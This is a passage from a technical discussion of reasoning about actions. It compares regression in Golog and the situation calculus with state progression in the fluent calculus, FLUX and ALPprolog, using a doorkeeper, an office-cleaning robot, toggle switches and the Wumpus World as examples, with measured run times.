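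(68) Waiting(x, Do(a, s)) ↔ Waiting(x, s) ∧ a ≠ Admit(x)

(69) Poss(Admit(x), s) → State(Do(Admit(x), s)) = State(s) − Waiting(x)

Admitting x is possible if x is waiting and the door is open. Opening and closing are always possible. The door's own axioms stay the same.

At the start the door is closed and only Ann and Bob are waiting. The doorkeeper's program is:

Open; while ∃x Waiting(x) do πx. Admit(x); Close

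The original interpreter carries the list of past actions and regresses each test to S0. The alternative is to carry the current state and look each test up there. The loop asks three times whether anyone is waiting:

| Actions so far | Test after regression | Current state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | ∃x Waiting(x, S0) | Waiting(Ann) ◦ Waiting(Bob) | Yes |
| Open, Admit(Ann) | ∃x [Waiting(x, S0) ∧ x ≠ Ann] | Waiting(Bob) | Yes |
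| Open, Admit(Ann), Admit(Bob) | ∃x [Waiting(x, S0) ∧ x ≠ Ann ∧ x ≠ Bob] | ∅ | No |

Regressing the three loop tests takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 replacements. Before each admission, the interpreter also checks that the visitor is waiting and the door is open, and these checks take another six replacements in total. The run on states takes four updates, one for each action, and seven lookups.

The difference grows quickly with the number of visitors. For 100 visitors, the run on histories takes 15,251 replacements, assuming the interpreter always picks someone who is still waiting. Of these, 5,050 are needed only to show that the door is still open. The run on states takes 102 updates and 301 lookups.

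To define runs on states, Schiffel and Thielscher replace the situations in Trans with states. A state does not record how it came about, but the robot still has to carry out the actions that the interpreter has chosen. They therefore add an argument h for the list of actions. The rule for a single action becomes:

(70) Trans(a, z, δ′, z′, h) ↔ Poss(a, z) ∧ δ′ = nil ∧ h = a ∧ ∃s [State(s) = z ∧ z′ = State(Do(a, s))]

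Many situations may have the state z, and we can take any of them as s. The update axioms refer to s only through the fluents that hold in it, so all these situations lead to the same next state.

In (66), the equation s′ = Do(a, s) only makes a term longer, whereas finding z′ in (70) requires updating the state. Performing an action therefore takes more computation on states than on histories, while evaluating a test takes less.

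By Schiffel and Thielscher's second theorem, the situation calculus axioms imply that a program can run from s to s′ if and only if the fluent calculus axioms imply that it can run from State(s) to State(s′) with the same actions. The proof takes each program construct in turn and uses the first theorem for actions and tests, so the starting situation must be executable. The new definitions cover the original Golog and the search operator, but not concurrent programs.

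### When regression is cheaper

Suppose a run has L actions and k tests per action, counting preconditions as tests. Each test concerns one fluent, and regression always goes back to S0. After i actions a test takes i replacements, so the total is:

k · (1 + 2 + … + L) = k · L · (L + 1) / 2

For long runs this is roughly kL²/2. A run on states needs L updates instead. Both need a lookup for each test, because a regressed test ends with a lookup in the initial facts, so the lookups cancel out of the comparison. If an update costs as much as u replacements, regression is cheaper when:

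(71) L + 1 < 2u / k

For example, if an update costs as much as ten replacements:

| Tests | Regression is cheaper for |
|---|---|
| 5 per action | up to 2 actions |
| 1 per action | up to 18 actions |
| 1 for every 10 actions | up to about 200 actions |

With one test per action, a run of 1,000 actions takes 500,500 replacements on histories, while the updates on states take as much computation as 10,000 replacements. Golog programs usually test often because most actions have preconditions to check.

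The estimate of kL²/2 is too high for fluents that change often. If some action settles a fluent's value at least once in every g actions, regression never goes back more than g steps, and the total is at most kgL. The total grows quadratically for fluents that stay the same for a long time, like the open door while the visitors file in. The estimate is too low if a fluent's new value depends on several others. Regression then has to follow all of them, which is why the formula for the lamp doubled at each step.

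### Does an update have to touch every fluent?

An agent can also keep its knowledge up to date using successor-state axioms. Schiffel and Thielscher describe this as regressing every fluent through the latest action and storing the results, which takes longer the more fluents the domain has. They argue that state update axioms involve only the fluents that the action affects.

This is true of the simplest method. If 10,000 visitors are waiting, it evaluates axiom (68) 10,000 times after each admission, although only one visitor's status changes. But the axioms don't require these repeated evaluations. Substituting Admit(Ann) for a in (63) shows that Closed doesn't change, and the same substitution in (68) shows that only Waiting(Ann) does. The progression methods for local-effect actions, as Claßen and Liu describe them, rely on this.

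Golog software already worked in a similar way before Schiffel and Thielscher made their claim. *Basic Action Projector (BAT)*, by Sardina, Levesque and Pagnucco (2002), is the part of IndiGolog that determines the values of fluents. To update its database, the program looks up which fluents an action sets, computes all their new values from the old database and only then stores them. It does not recompute the other fluents. However, the programmer enters the effects as separate rules that name the action, so the program doesn't have to extract them from a finished successor-state axiom.

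That extraction is the work that comes from the axioms. State update axioms list an action's effects in one place, whereas successor-state axioms spread them over the fluents. A program can collect the effects from successor-state axioms by substituting every kind of action into every axiom. In the door domain with visitors, this takes six substitutions, three of which yield an effect. With 100 kinds of action and 1,000 kinds of fluent, it takes 100,000 substitutions, but the program needs to do them only once, before the run.

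The number of steps grows quadratically because the agent reasons backward, which it can do with either kind of axiom. By (69), a state update axiom, the door is closed after Ann comes in if and only if it was closed before. Tracing this back through 100 admissions takes 100 steps, just as it does with (63).

Schiffel and Thielscher built a Golog interpreter in FLUX and report that it was more efficient than LeGolog, an earlier interpreter, on an extended version of a standard Golog scenario. They give no figures. Their interpreter changed both the axioms and the direction of reasoning, so a faster run cannot show which change was responsible. IndiGolog would allow a cleaner comparison, because the component that evaluates tests is separate from the rules for running programs. De Giacomo and colleagues note that this component could be replaced with a database, or even with a component based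 on the fluent calculus.

### Using sensors to stop early

One remedy for long histories is to stop regressing as soon as a sensor reading settles the question. De Giacomo and Levesque, in *Progression and Regression Using Sensors*, attach conditions, called guards, to successor-state axioms and to axioms about sensors. For a single door, with a sensor that reads 0 when the door is closed, their example becomes:

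(72) Alone(s) → [Closed(Do(a, s)) ↔ a = Close ∨ (Closed(s) ∧ a ≠ Open)]

(73) AtDoor(s) → [Closed(s) ↔ DoorSensor(s) = 0]

If the robot is alone in the building, only its own actions move the door. If it is standing at the door, its sensor shows whether the door is closed. The history now records the sensor readings after each action as well as the actions.

Suppose the robot has performed 1,000 actions, was last at the door 12 actions ago and has been alone since. Regression uses (72) to go back 12 steps to a situation where (73) applies, then takes the answer from the recorded reading without examining the other 988 actions.

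How much work the shortcut saves depends on how hard the guards are to check. Here the robot has to establish that it was alone in 12 situations and look for a situation in which it was at the door. If each check requires a long regression, the shortcut may not reduce the work at all. De Giacomo and Levesque show that when the guards of the sensor axioms do not depend on each other circularly, regression can handle the guards too, and theorem proving is needed only for S0.

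The main reason for using sensors was that in a building with other occupants, the door may move without any action by the robot, so no successor-state axiom without a guard would be correct. Speed was a lesser reason. Sensors can also supply facts that were unknown at the start. In another example, a robot's sonar measures the distance to a wall, but only within a certain range. If the sonar reads 8 and the robot then backs away five one-unit steps, out of range, regression to the last valid reading gives a distance of 13. Regression to S0 would not give the distance if the initial distance was unknown.

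Regression with guards can fail to find an answer. If the robot knows nothing about the door, "the door is closed or it is not" is still true, but neither half can be regressed. De Giacomo and Levesque therefore define just-in-time histories, which contain enough actions and sensor readings to settle every fluent in the question. They prove that regression always succeeds for these histories. They leave open how to update the initial database under guarded axioms.

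### Storing values and updating the database

Sardina and colleagues' program can also avoid repeated work by storing the values of fluents that the programmer marks, each with the history in which the program computed it. When the program regresses a marked fluent, it checks for a stored value at every step. In the visitor example, it has already established that the door was open before the previous admission, so it only has to go back one action. The program still uses regression, but it carries each tested fluent through each action only once. With 100 visitors, it makes 100 replacements instead of 5,050 to show that the door is still open.

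The history still grows. Standard Golog never updates its initial knowledge, as *ALPprolog* (2011) points out, although one version does so periodically. By default, Sardina and colleagues' program may update once the history has more than 20 actions and must update once it has more than 40. To update, it applies all but the latest five actions to the initial database and removes the applied actions from the history. The resulting database replaces the facts about S0, so regression only has to go back to the situation that database describes.

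If the agent updates its database only when forced to, no test goes back more than 40 steps, however long the agent has run. For 1,000 actions with one test each and no stored values, this reduces the number of replacements from 500,500 to about 22,000. The agent also has to make nearly 1,000 updates, almost as many as if it updated after every action.

Delaying updates therefore avoids few of them, but it lets the agent choose when to do them. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest using idle time, such as while a robot carries out a physical action. If the updates fall behind, the agent can regress its questions to the last updated point. The main loop of IndiGolog, which Sardina, Levesque and Pagnucco (2002) published as *IndiGolog Top Level Executor (Version 5)*, checks in every cycle whether an update is due. It can also update the database earlier, when the program is only waiting for an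 outside event.

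## The office-cleaning robot: partial knowledge, sensing and measured run times

The main example in Thielscher's paper on FLUX is a robot that empties the waste bins on one floor of an office building in the evening. It must not enter an office where someone is still working. Unlike the doorkeeper's program, which starts with a complete list of who is waiting, the robot does not know in advance which offices are occupied. Its light sensor responds whenever an adjacent room is occupied, but does not show where the light comes from.

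The floor is a grid of five by five squares, some of them offices and some hallway. In the square (x, y), x counts from west to east and y from south to north, and the robot's home is (1,1). The fluents are At(x, y), Facing(d), Cleaned(x, y) and Occupied(x, y). The robot can clean the square it is on, turn clockwise by 90 degrees, or go forward one square. Light at a square means that at least one of its four neighbours is occupied. If Next(x, y, u, v) means that (u, v) is one step north, east, south or west of (x, y), then for a state z:

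(74) Light(x, y, z) ↔ ∃u ∃v [Next(x, y, u, v) ∧ Holds(Occupied(u, v), z)]

### Two readings and one occupied office

At the start, the robot knows that its home, the hallway and everything outside the building are unoccupied. It cleans (1,1) and goes north to (1,2), a hallway square, where it senses no light. Office (1,3) must therefore be empty, so the robot goes in and cleans it. There it does sense light. The state is now:

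(75) At(1,3) ◦ Facing(North) ◦ Cleaned(1,1) ◦ Cleaned(1,2) ◦ Cleaned(1,3) ◦ z

By (74), someone is in (2,3), (1,4), (0,3) or (1,2). But (0,3) is outside the building and (1,2) is hallway, which leaves:

Holds(Occupied(2,3), z) ∨ Holds(Occupied(1,4), z)

The robot cannot safely enter either office, so it goes back to (1,2), turns east and moves to (2,2), a hallway square next to (2,3). It senses no light there, so (2,3) is empty and, given the earlier reading, (1,4) is occupied. The "or" from that reading still held after the moves in between because it concerns z, and moving, turning and cleaning change only other parts of the state.

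The control program tries the four directions at each square. The robot enters a neighbouring square only if it knows that the square is unoccupied and does not know that it has already cleaned it. When no direction is left, the robot goes back one step along its path. In Thielscher's scenario four offices are occupied. By the time the robot returns home, it has identified all four and emptied all the other bins except the one in office (5,1).

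That office is empty, but it is in a corner, and the robot sensed light at both squares next to it. The readings would have been the same if someone were also working in (5,1), so even a perfect reasoner would have to stay out. Thielscher states that the fluent calculus can be used to prove that the program always terminates with the robot at home, that the robot cleans the whole hallway, and that it never enters an occupied office if its sensor works correctly.

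### A list with an open end

FLUX programs are logic programs, written in an extension of the language Prolog. FLUX stores the state in (75) as a list, with 1 for north and the fluents in any order:

[at(1,3), cleaned(1,3), cleaned(1,2), cleaned(1,1), facing(1) | Z]

The variable Z corresponds to z, so a fluent missing from the list may still be true. Constraints on Z record whatever else the robot knows:

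| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| not_holds(f, Z) | f is not in Z |
| not_holds_all(f, Z) | no instance of f is in Z, whatever values its variables take |
| or_holds([f₁, …, fₙ], Z) | at least one of f₁ to fₙ is in Z |
| duplicate_free(Z) | no fluent is in Z twice |

For example, not_holds_all(occupied(0,_), Z) means that no square in column 0, just outside the west wall, is occupied. The underscore stands for any row.

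The solver consists of 18 main rules in a language called Constraint Handling Rules, along with some auxiliary definitions. Each rule replaces constraints with simpler ones. The light at (1,3) first produces an or_holds constraint with four fluents, and the rules process it as follows:

1. They compare the four fluents with the known part of the list. No fluent there has the form Occupied(x, y), so the constraint passes on to Z unchanged.
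2. The constraint about column 0 removes Occupied(0,3), and the one about the hallway removes Occupied(1,2). Two fluents remain.
3. The reading at (2,2) adds not_holds(occupied(2,3), Z), which removes Occupied(2,3).
4. An "or" with one fluent left is simply a fact, so Occupied(1,4) joins the list.

Fluents with unknown arguments need one more step. Suppose office x or office 1 is occupied, and the list begins with Occupied(y), where y is unknown. The rules turn this into four alternatives: x = y, 1 = y, Occupied(x) is in the rest of the list, or Occupied(1) is in the rest of the list. A standard arithmetic solver then handles the equations. Thielscher proves each rule correct from the axioms about states, so every conclusion the rules produce follows logically.

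### Adding, removing and cancelling

An update removes some fluents from the list and then adds others. To remove a fluent f, FLUX first determines what it knows about f:

- If f must be true, FLUX takes it out of the list.
- If f must be false, the list stays as it is.
- If f may be either, FLUX deletes every piece of partial information that could concern f, then records that f is false.

Adding works the same way, except that f ends up in the list. Thielscher calls the deletion in the third case cancelling.

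We can illustrate one of his abstract examples with lamps. The lamp in an unidentified room y is on, and so is at least one of the lamps in rooms A and B. The robot switches off the lamp in A without knowing whether it was on. FLUX deletes On(y), because y might be A, and deletes the disjunction On(A) ∨ On(B), because it mentions On(A). The new description contains only the fact that the lamp in A is off. It no longer implies that the lamp in y is on if y is not A, although this is still true.

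STRIPS also deleted every clause that mentioned a fact it was about to change, but FLUX cancels only when the fluent's value is unknown. In the earlier example of the door and the window, the FLUX state records that the door is open before the robot closes it, so FLUX cancels nothing and keeps the conclusion that the window is open.

The cleaning robot never loses information by cancelling. It always knows its position and direction, and none of its actions changes who is in an office. It may not know whether a bin was already empty, but in that case it has no partial information about the bin that it could lose.

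### Knowledge as truth in every possible state

Since the robot may enter only offices it knows to be empty, its program needs a definition of knowing. Thielscher, in *Representing the Knowledge of a Robot*, adds one predicate to the fluent calculus. KState(s, z) means that, as far as the robot knows in situation s, the state may be z. The robot knows a fluent if it is true in all these states:

(76) Knows(f, s) means ∀z [KState(s, z) → Holds(f, z)]

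The robot knows that f is false if f is false in all possible states. If f is true in some and false in others, the robot does not know whether f is true. A further axiom makes the actual state one of the possible states, so whatever the robot knows is true.

After the robot senses light at (1,3), every possible state has someone in (2,3) or (1,4), so the robot knows that some office is occupied. But (2,3) is empty in some possible states and (1,4) is empty in others, so the robot does not know that any particular office is occupied.

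Sensing removes possible states. For a robot that checks whether door x is closed, with s′ for Do(SenseDoor(x), s), the axiom is:

(77) KState(s′, z) ↔ [Holds(Closed(x), s) ↔ Holds(Closed(x), z)] ∧ KState(s, z)

After the robot checks a door, the states that remain possible are those that agree with whether the door is actually open. Suppose the robot knows that Door1 or Door2 is open, but not which. If it checks Door1, it will either find it open or infer that Door2 is open. We can therefore prove in advance that the robot will know of a particular open door after checking, though not which door it will be.

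Other actions change each possible state in the way they would change the real one. Going forward moves the robot in every possible state, then removes the states that conflict with the light sensor's reading. Removing states can also reveal facts about the past. In another of Thielscher's examples, the robot starts at (1,1) without knowing whether it faces north or east. It goes forward, senses no light, and then learns from a location sensor that it is at (1,2), so it must have been facing north, and office (1,3) must be empty.

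Listing all the possible states is usually impractical. On a floor of six by six squares where only three are known to be unoccupied, the other 33 allow more than eight billion combinations. FLUX looks for contradictions instead. To find out whether the robot knows that (1,4) is occupied, FLUX adds the constraint that (1,4) is unoccupied. If the constraints now contradict each other, no possible state has (1,4) unoccupied, so the robot knows that it is occupied.

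This method treats the incomplete description as if it were the robot's knowledge. Thielscher proves in *Inferring Implicit State Knowledge and Plans with Sensing Actions* that this is correct if the robot knows nothing about the initial state beyond its description and knows exactly what its actions do.

Sensing needs extra care in this proof because its result is not determined in advance. Suppose the robot dips litmus paper, which turns red in acid, into a solution. Before the robot looks at the paper, it knows only that the paper is red if and only if the solution is acidic. After it looks, it knows either that the paper is red and the solution is acidic, or that neither is true. Because what it knows depends on the sensor reading, the update takes that reading as an additional input. The sensor supplies the reading when the robot is acting, but when the robot is planning it has to consider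 both possible readings.

### Knowledge in the situation calculus

The situation calculus had an account of knowledge before the fluent calculus did. Robert Moore introduced one in 1985, and in 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque combined it with successor-state axioms. They use possible situations in place of possible states. K(s, s′) means that, as far as the robot knows in s, it might be in s′. K then behaves like any other fluent and has its own successor-state axiom. For actions that involve no sensing, Thielscher gives it as:

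(78) K(Do(a, s), s″) ↔ ∃s′ [K(s, s′) ∧ s″ = Do(a, s′)]

After an action, the situations the robot might be in are those that result from doing that action in a situation it might have been in before. For a sensing action, the axiom also requires s′ to agree with s about the fluent that the robot senses. A fluent that the action does not change has the same value in each new situation as in the situation before it, so the robot keeps its knowledge of that fluent without any frame axioms for knowledge.

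K relates situations to situations, so each s′ has its own alternatives, and we can apply the definition of knowing again in s′. The axioms can therefore describe a robot that knows that it does not know whether (1,4) is occupied. KState relates a situation to a state, which contains no information about what the robot would consider possible in it, so this version of the fluent calculus cannot express knowledge about one's own knowledge. A FLUX program can still test whether the robot lacks a piece of knowledge, as the cleaning program does for squares the robot may already have cleaned, but the robot cannot know that it lacks that knowledge.

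Thielscher accepts this restriction because reasoning with nested knowledge takes a lot of computation, whereas possible states allow the simple test for contradictions.

He also finds it unintuitive that a robot should be unsure of its situation, since a situation is only a list of the robot's own actions. This objection seems weaker than the one about computation. By (78), all the alternatives after an action end with that same action, so the robot knows what it has done. The theory needs alternatives to S0 to represent the robot's uncertainty about what was true at the start.

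A more practical difference concerns robots that do not understand their own actions. In (78), the same successor-state axioms determine what happens in the real situation and in the situations the robot considers possible. The fluent calculus describes the two separately. Thielscher's example is a button that opens a closed door and closes an open one. A robot he calls Dumbie knows only that pressing the button may affect the door. If Dumbie starts in front of a door it knows is closed, it can open the door but can never know that it has done so, because after any number of presses it still considers it possible that the door is closed.

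A second robot, Blindie, knows what the button does but cannot see the door. If it does not know whether the door is open, each press changes the door from open to closed, or the reverse, in every possible state, so Blindie still does not know. Both calculi can describe Blindie. To describe Dumbie in the situation calculus, a designer could add a fluent for whether the button is connected and leave its value unknown to the robot, which also makes it impossible for the robot to know that the door is open. The fluent calculus can describe Dumbie without this hidden fluent.

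### Where the solver stops looking

Adding a constraint in FLUX takes time proportional to the number of constraints already stored. According to Thielscher's *Reasoning about actions with CHRs and Finite Domain Constraints*, a solver that found every consequence would need exponential time. FLUX achieves linear time by limiting both what a description can contain and how much inference the solver performs.

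When facts contain no variables, the limit on descriptions ensures that the rules find every contradiction. An or_holds constraint can join only positive facts, such as "(2,3) is occupied" and "(1,4) is occupied". It gets shorter only when one of its facts turns out to be false, and the rules remove such facts immediately. If every constraint still has a fact left at the end, all the remaining facts can be true at once, which gives a possible state. Everything the cleaning robot learns about the offices is free of variables, so with the faster method it can enter every office that it could enter with a complete reasoner.

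Facts with variables can have consequences that the arithmetic solver misses, because it simplifies an "and" or an "or" only when one of its equations or inequalities is already certain to be true or false. Suppose a corridor has offices 1, 2 and 3, and the description contains Occupied(x), Occupied(y) and Occupied(w), where x, y and w are three different numbers from 1 to 3. All three offices must then be occupied. To check whether the robot knows this about office 1, FLUX assumes that office 1 is unoccupied, which restricts x, y and w to 2 and 3. Three different numbers cannot be chosen from two, but the solver finds no contradiction because any two of the variables can still differ. FLUX therefore concludes that the robot does not know that office 1 is occupied.

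### The toggle switch

Information can also disappear during an update because FLUX has no way to store it. Thielscher's example has three switches, T1, T2 and T3, and an action Alter(x) that toggles switch x between open and closed. The robot knows that T1 is closed and that T2 or T3 is open. The program for Alter has to distinguish whether the robot knows the switch is open, knows it is closed, or does not know which.

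When the robot alters T1, it knows the old position and therefore the new one. When it alters T2, it does not know the old position, so FLUX cancels the "or" that mentions T2. This is right as far as it goes, because "T2 or T3 is open" may now be false. But the old information still has a consequence:

(79) Open(T2) → Open(T3)

If T2 is open now, it was closed before, so T3 must have been the open one. Going through the combinations confirms this:

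| T2 and T3 before | T2 and T3 after altering T2 | Possible in FLUX after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Open, open | Closed, open | Yes |
| Open, closed | Closed, closed | Yes |
| Closed, open | Open, open | Yes |
| Closed, closed (ruled out) | Open, closed (ruled out) | Yes |

FLUX ends up with no information about T2 or T3, so it also allows the last combination. If the robot then sees that T2 is open, it should know that T3 is open too, but in FLUX it has to go and check T3.

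Thielscher replies that an agent with weaker knowledge still draws only correct conclusions. FLUX allows every possible state and some impossible ones. A fact that is true in every state FLUX allows is therefore true in every possible state, so an agent with the full axioms would also know everything the FLUX agent knows.

The reply covers conclusions of the form "the robot knows f" but not "the robot does not know f", which may be true in FLUX and false according to the axioms. How much this matters depends on how the program uses the test. The cleaning robot enters an office only if it knows that the office is unoccupied, so missing knowledge could keep it out of an empty office but could not send it into an occupied one. The program also checks that the robot does not know the office to be clean, but a mistake there would only make the robot clean the office twice. A program that let the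 robot enter any office not known to be occupied would be unsafe, and each piece of lost information would increase the risk.

The lost implication is not longer than the "or" it would replace. Alter(x) is a local-effect action because it changes only the switch it names, so Lin and Reiter's progression method produces (79) directly. The difficulty comes later, in checking the description for contradictions. Written as an "or", (79) is "T2 is closed or T3 is open", which contains a negative fact. If a description can contain any mixture of positive and negative facts in its "or" constraints, this check is NP-complete, and no known method does it in linear time. Thielscher later worked on constraints for implications in FLUX.

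A FLUX programmer can keep the dependency by splitting the description into cases. Thielscher's litmus test program has one case in which the solution is acidic and the paper turns red, and another in which the solution is not acidic and nothing changes. FLUX goes through both cases when it tests what the robot knows. Looking at the paper eliminates one of them, so the robot then knows whether the solution is acidic. If Alter were programmed this way, T2 would be open after the action only in the case where T3 is open. However, each action of this kind can double the number of cases, so the programmer has to decide for each one whether to keep the dependency and accept more cases.

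### FLUX against Golog

Thielscher compared the speed of FLUX and Golog by running the same cleaning-robot strategy in both. Ordinary Golog treats any fact missing from its initial description as false, so every office not listed as occupied would count as empty. He therefore used a version that Reiter published in 2001 for agents with sensors and incomplete knowledge.

Reiter's version stores the initial facts as prime implicates. These are the "or" statements that follow from the facts but would no longer follow if any part were removed. For instance, "A or B" and "not B or C" together imply "A or C". Once a program has computed all the prime implicates, it can check whether another "or" statement follows by looking for a prime implicate contained in it. But there can be exponentially many. To test a condition during a run, the program regresses it to the initial situation and checks the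 result against the stored prime implicates. It also regresses each sensor reading and adds the result to the set.

The experiments used square floors of five sizes. At the start, the robot knew only that its home and the two squares next to it were unoccupied. For each size, Thielscher averaged the run times over ten runs with randomly chosen occupied squares, on a 1,733 MHz processor. FLUX was so much faster that he plotted the times on an exponential scale. He also measured how long the robot took to select an action at different stages of a run on six-by-six floors, again averaging over ten runs. The Golog program took longer to choose later actions than earlier ones.

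Thielscher had already compared FLUX and Golog on the cleaning robot in experiments from 2002. According to Thielscher's summary, the time FLUX needed for an action grew only linearly with the robot's knowledge of the floor and did not depend on how many actions the robot had already performed. Golog's times appeared to grow polynomially over the course of a run.

The 2002 experiments also included a much longer mail-delivery task. FLUX computed the effects of hundreds of actions per second and handled problems that required reasoning about several thousand actions. At 200 actions per second, a plan with 5,000 actions would take 25 seconds. The mail robot had complete knowledge, so it used a special variant of FLUX for that case and did not need the constraint solver. These runs show that updating a list of facts stays fast over long histories, but they did not test the solver.

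### What the run times can show

Thielscher gives three reasons for the result on the cleaning robot. Inference in FLUX takes linear time, while inference with prime implicates can take exponential time. FLUX updates its description after each action, while Golog regresses every question through the whole history. State update axioms also leave unaffected constraints as they are. All three differences were present in every run, so the total times cannot show how much each contributed.

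The growth during a run is more informative, because the floor, the program and the axioms stay the same while the history gets longer. Regression should cause this growth, since each new action adds a step to every later test. Sensor readings may also contribute, because the Golog program has more of them to check as the run goes on. But FLUX accumulates the same readings, and its time per action grew only linearly with their number.

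The exponential worst case for prime implicates probably mattered less, at least if the Golog program wrote each reading directly as a statement about the offices. Light at a square gives a disjunction of positive facts, and no light gives up to four negative facts. Combining these can shorten or remove a disjunction but never creates a longer one, so the readings would produce few prime implicates. If the program treated light as a separate fluent linked to the offices by (74), there could be many more.

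The domain also suits FLUX. Its constraints can express exactly what the robot learns about the offices, and no action makes any of that information uncertain again. With toggle switches, FLUX would probably still be fast, but it would draw fewer conclusions than Golog, and a fair comparison would have to count the missed conclusions as well as the run time. Thielscher designed FLUX, and he and his colleagues also wrote the Golog version of the program. Someone who worked on Golog might have found ways to speed it up. Such improvements could reduce the gap considerably, but Golog's run times would still grow as long as every test went back to the initial situation.

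Golog can avoid reasoning back to the initial situation by updating its initial database, as IndiGolog does. Thielscher objects in a footnote that progression in the situation calculus is not always definable in first-order logic. The objection is correct in general but does not apply to this robot. If its actions name the squares and directions involved, as in Go(1, 1, 1, 2) for a move from (1,1) to (1,2), each action has only local effects, and Liu and Lakemeyer's later theorem guarantees a first-order progression.

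A test of the axioms themselves would therefore keep the solver and the direction of reasoning fixed. One program could update the robot's description of the state using effects collected from successor-state axioms, and another could use state update axioms. Both would pass the results to the same constraint solver. For the cleaning robot, the two programs would make the same changes to the same list, because Go replaces one position with another whichever axioms describe it. Any difference in speed would come from finding the effects, which the first program could do once before the run. The measured advantage of FLUX is therefore evidence for keeping an up-to-date description of the state and restricting what it can express, but not evidence that one axiom per action is faster than one axiom per fluent.

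## The Wumpus World: how the choice of state description affects speed

The comparison of FLUX with Golog varied the axioms, the direction of reasoning and the state description at once. Experiments on another grid, the Wumpus World, come closer to varying only the state description.

The Wumpus World is a game from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. An agent searches for gold in a cave laid out as a grid of squares. Some squares contain bottomless pits, and one contains a monster, the Wumpus. The agent dies if it enters a square with a pit or a live Wumpus. It feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the Wumpus, but neither shows which neighbouring square contains the pit or the Wumpus. The agent has one arrow for shooting the Wumpus.

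### Storing a breeze

The agent starts at (1,1) and feels no breeze there, so (1,2) and (2,1) have no pits. It moves to (2,1), where it does feel a breeze. Of the four neighbours, (1,1) is safe and (2,0) is outside the cave, which leaves:

(80) Pit(2,2) ∨ Pit(3,1)

The agent then turns back and goes to (1,2), where there is no breeze, so (2,2) has no pit. By (80), there must therefore be a pit in (3,1).

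In *A FLUX Agent for the Wumpus World*, Thielscher represents a breeze as an or_holds constraint, like the light in the office building example. The solver shortens this constraint to the two possible pits in (80), and the reading at (1,2) then reduces it to the single fact Pit(3,1).

A breeze can never prove that a square is safe. However many breezes the agent has felt, there could still be a pit in every unvisited square, except those next to a square without a breeze. An agent that enters only squares it knows are safe therefore has little use for (80), though it can still help indirectly. In Thielscher's version the Wumpus is never in a pit, so finding a pit can narrow down where the Wumpus is.

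Thielscher ran this cautious agent on 100 random caves for each of six grid sizes, with a 20 percent chance of a pit in each square. The average time per action rose from 0.028 seconds on the smallest grid to 0.058 on the largest. About 36 percent of such caves have a pit next to the starting square, which leaves a cautious agent nowhere to go. The agent found the gold in only 45 of the 100 smallest caves and 13 of the 100 largest. The averages therefore include many runs in which it learned very little. When Thielscher used a much larger grid with a 5 percent chance of pits, the agent usually had to explore large parts of the cave, and the time per action rose to 0.77 seconds.

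### Possible values in IndiGolog

In *The Wumpus World in IndiGolog*, Sardina and Vassos (2005) applied the situation calculus to the same game. Their code, *wumpus.pl* (Vassos and Sardina, 2005), gives every fluent a set of possible values. The agent knows a fluent's value when only one possibility is left.

The Wumpus's position is a single fluent. On the program's 8×8 grid, it starts with 63 possible values, one for each square except (1,1). Smelling a stench rules out every square that is not next to the agent, while smelling none rules out the adjacent squares. If the agent smells a stench at (2,1), the Wumpus must be in (2,2) or (3,1). A stench at (1,2) then rules out (3,1), so the Wumpus is in (2,2).

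This works because there is only one Wumpus. A cave can have many pits, so each square has its own pit fluent, which may be true, false or not yet known. Such a description cannot express (80) because it cannot relate the pit fluents of two squares.

The program partly makes up for this with a rule about breezes. A breeze proves that a square has a pit if the agent already knows that none of the other neighbours has one. At (2,1) the agent does not yet know that either (2,2) or (3,1) is free of pits, so the breeze changes nothing. Learning later that (2,2) is safe does not help either, because the program checks the rule against what the agent knew when it felt the breeze. To find the pit in (3,1), the agent would have to return to (2,1) and sense the breeze again.

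A breeze cannot prove that a square is safe, so the loss never keeps the agent out of a square that a perfect reasoner would enter knowing it had no pit. The program also has no rule connecting pits with the Wumpus's position, so finding a pit would not help the agent locate the Wumpus.

*ALPprolog*, citing Sardina and Vassos, describes the version of Golog that periodically updates its knowledge as slightly slower than FLUX, but gives no figures. If that is right, most of FLUX's growing advantage over ordinary Golog disappears once the Golog program stops reasoning back to the start. The small remaining difference could come from the axioms, the state descriptions or the programming.

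### Working out the consequences in advance

Conrad Drescher and Thielscher designed the language ALPprolog for agents that store large numbers of facts about particular objects. Like FLUX, it uses fluent calculus axioms and updates the state after every action, but it stores the agent's knowledge as prime implicates, as Reiter's version of Golog for incomplete knowledge does.

An ALPprolog state is a sorted list. Each entry is either a single fact, which may be negative, or a list of alternatives. After the breeze at (2,1), one entry is:

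[pit(2,2), pit(3,1)]

When the agent feels no breeze at (1,2), the program adds neg(pit(2,2)), combines it with the existing entries and deletes any that have become redundant. This replaces the entry above with the single fact pit(3,1). Because the program updates its entries after every reading, it can answer later questions by looking through the list.

Updates are also simple. The program deletes every entry that mentions a fluent the action affects, then adds the effects. In STRIPS, this deletion could lose information, as when the robot closed the door and the program lost the fact that the window was open. With prime implicates, "the window is open" is already a separate entry, so it remains when the program deletes the entries that mention the door. The deletion therefore has the same result as Lin and Reiter's forgetting.

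In return, ALPprolog accepts several restrictions:

- Stored facts cannot contain variables. FLUX can state with one constraint that a whole row has no pits, but ALPprolog needs an entry for each square.
- Actions can affect only objects that their preconditions identify, which excludes open effects such as those of the bomb.
- If an action has different effects in different cases and the agent does not know which case applies, the reasoning is incomplete. The toggle switch is an action of this kind.
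- The program looks for a single answer to a question. If the gold is in square 4 or 5, asking for a square that contains it fails, although asking for two squares of which one contains it succeeds.

ALPprolog is meant for agents that act immediately, so it does not plan ahead. But it can store any "or" between particular facts, including negative ones. Its initial knowledge could include "T2 is closed or T3 is open", the fact that went missing in the three-switch example and that FLUX cannot store.

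### The same actions with two kinds of list

In *Action Logic Programs*, Drescher (2011) ran ALPprolog and FLUX on solvable caves of four sizes. Neither program used variables in its state. Drescher sorted the initial facts, which was enough to make both agents choose the same actions.

He used two models of the cave. The small model keeps the information about which squares are neighbours outside the state. The big model includes it in the state, although it never changes. The times are in seconds for a whole run:

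| Grid | Actions | ALPprolog, small | FLUX, small | ALPprolog, big | FLUX, big |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 26 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 2.11 |
| 8×8 | 96 | 0.57 | 20.63 | 1.14 | 101.51 |
| 16×16 | 372 | 36.89 | 622.04 | 55.59 | 4,807.37 |
| 32×32 | 1,559 | 1,655.48 | 30,836.21 | 2,582.83 | 307,421.21 |

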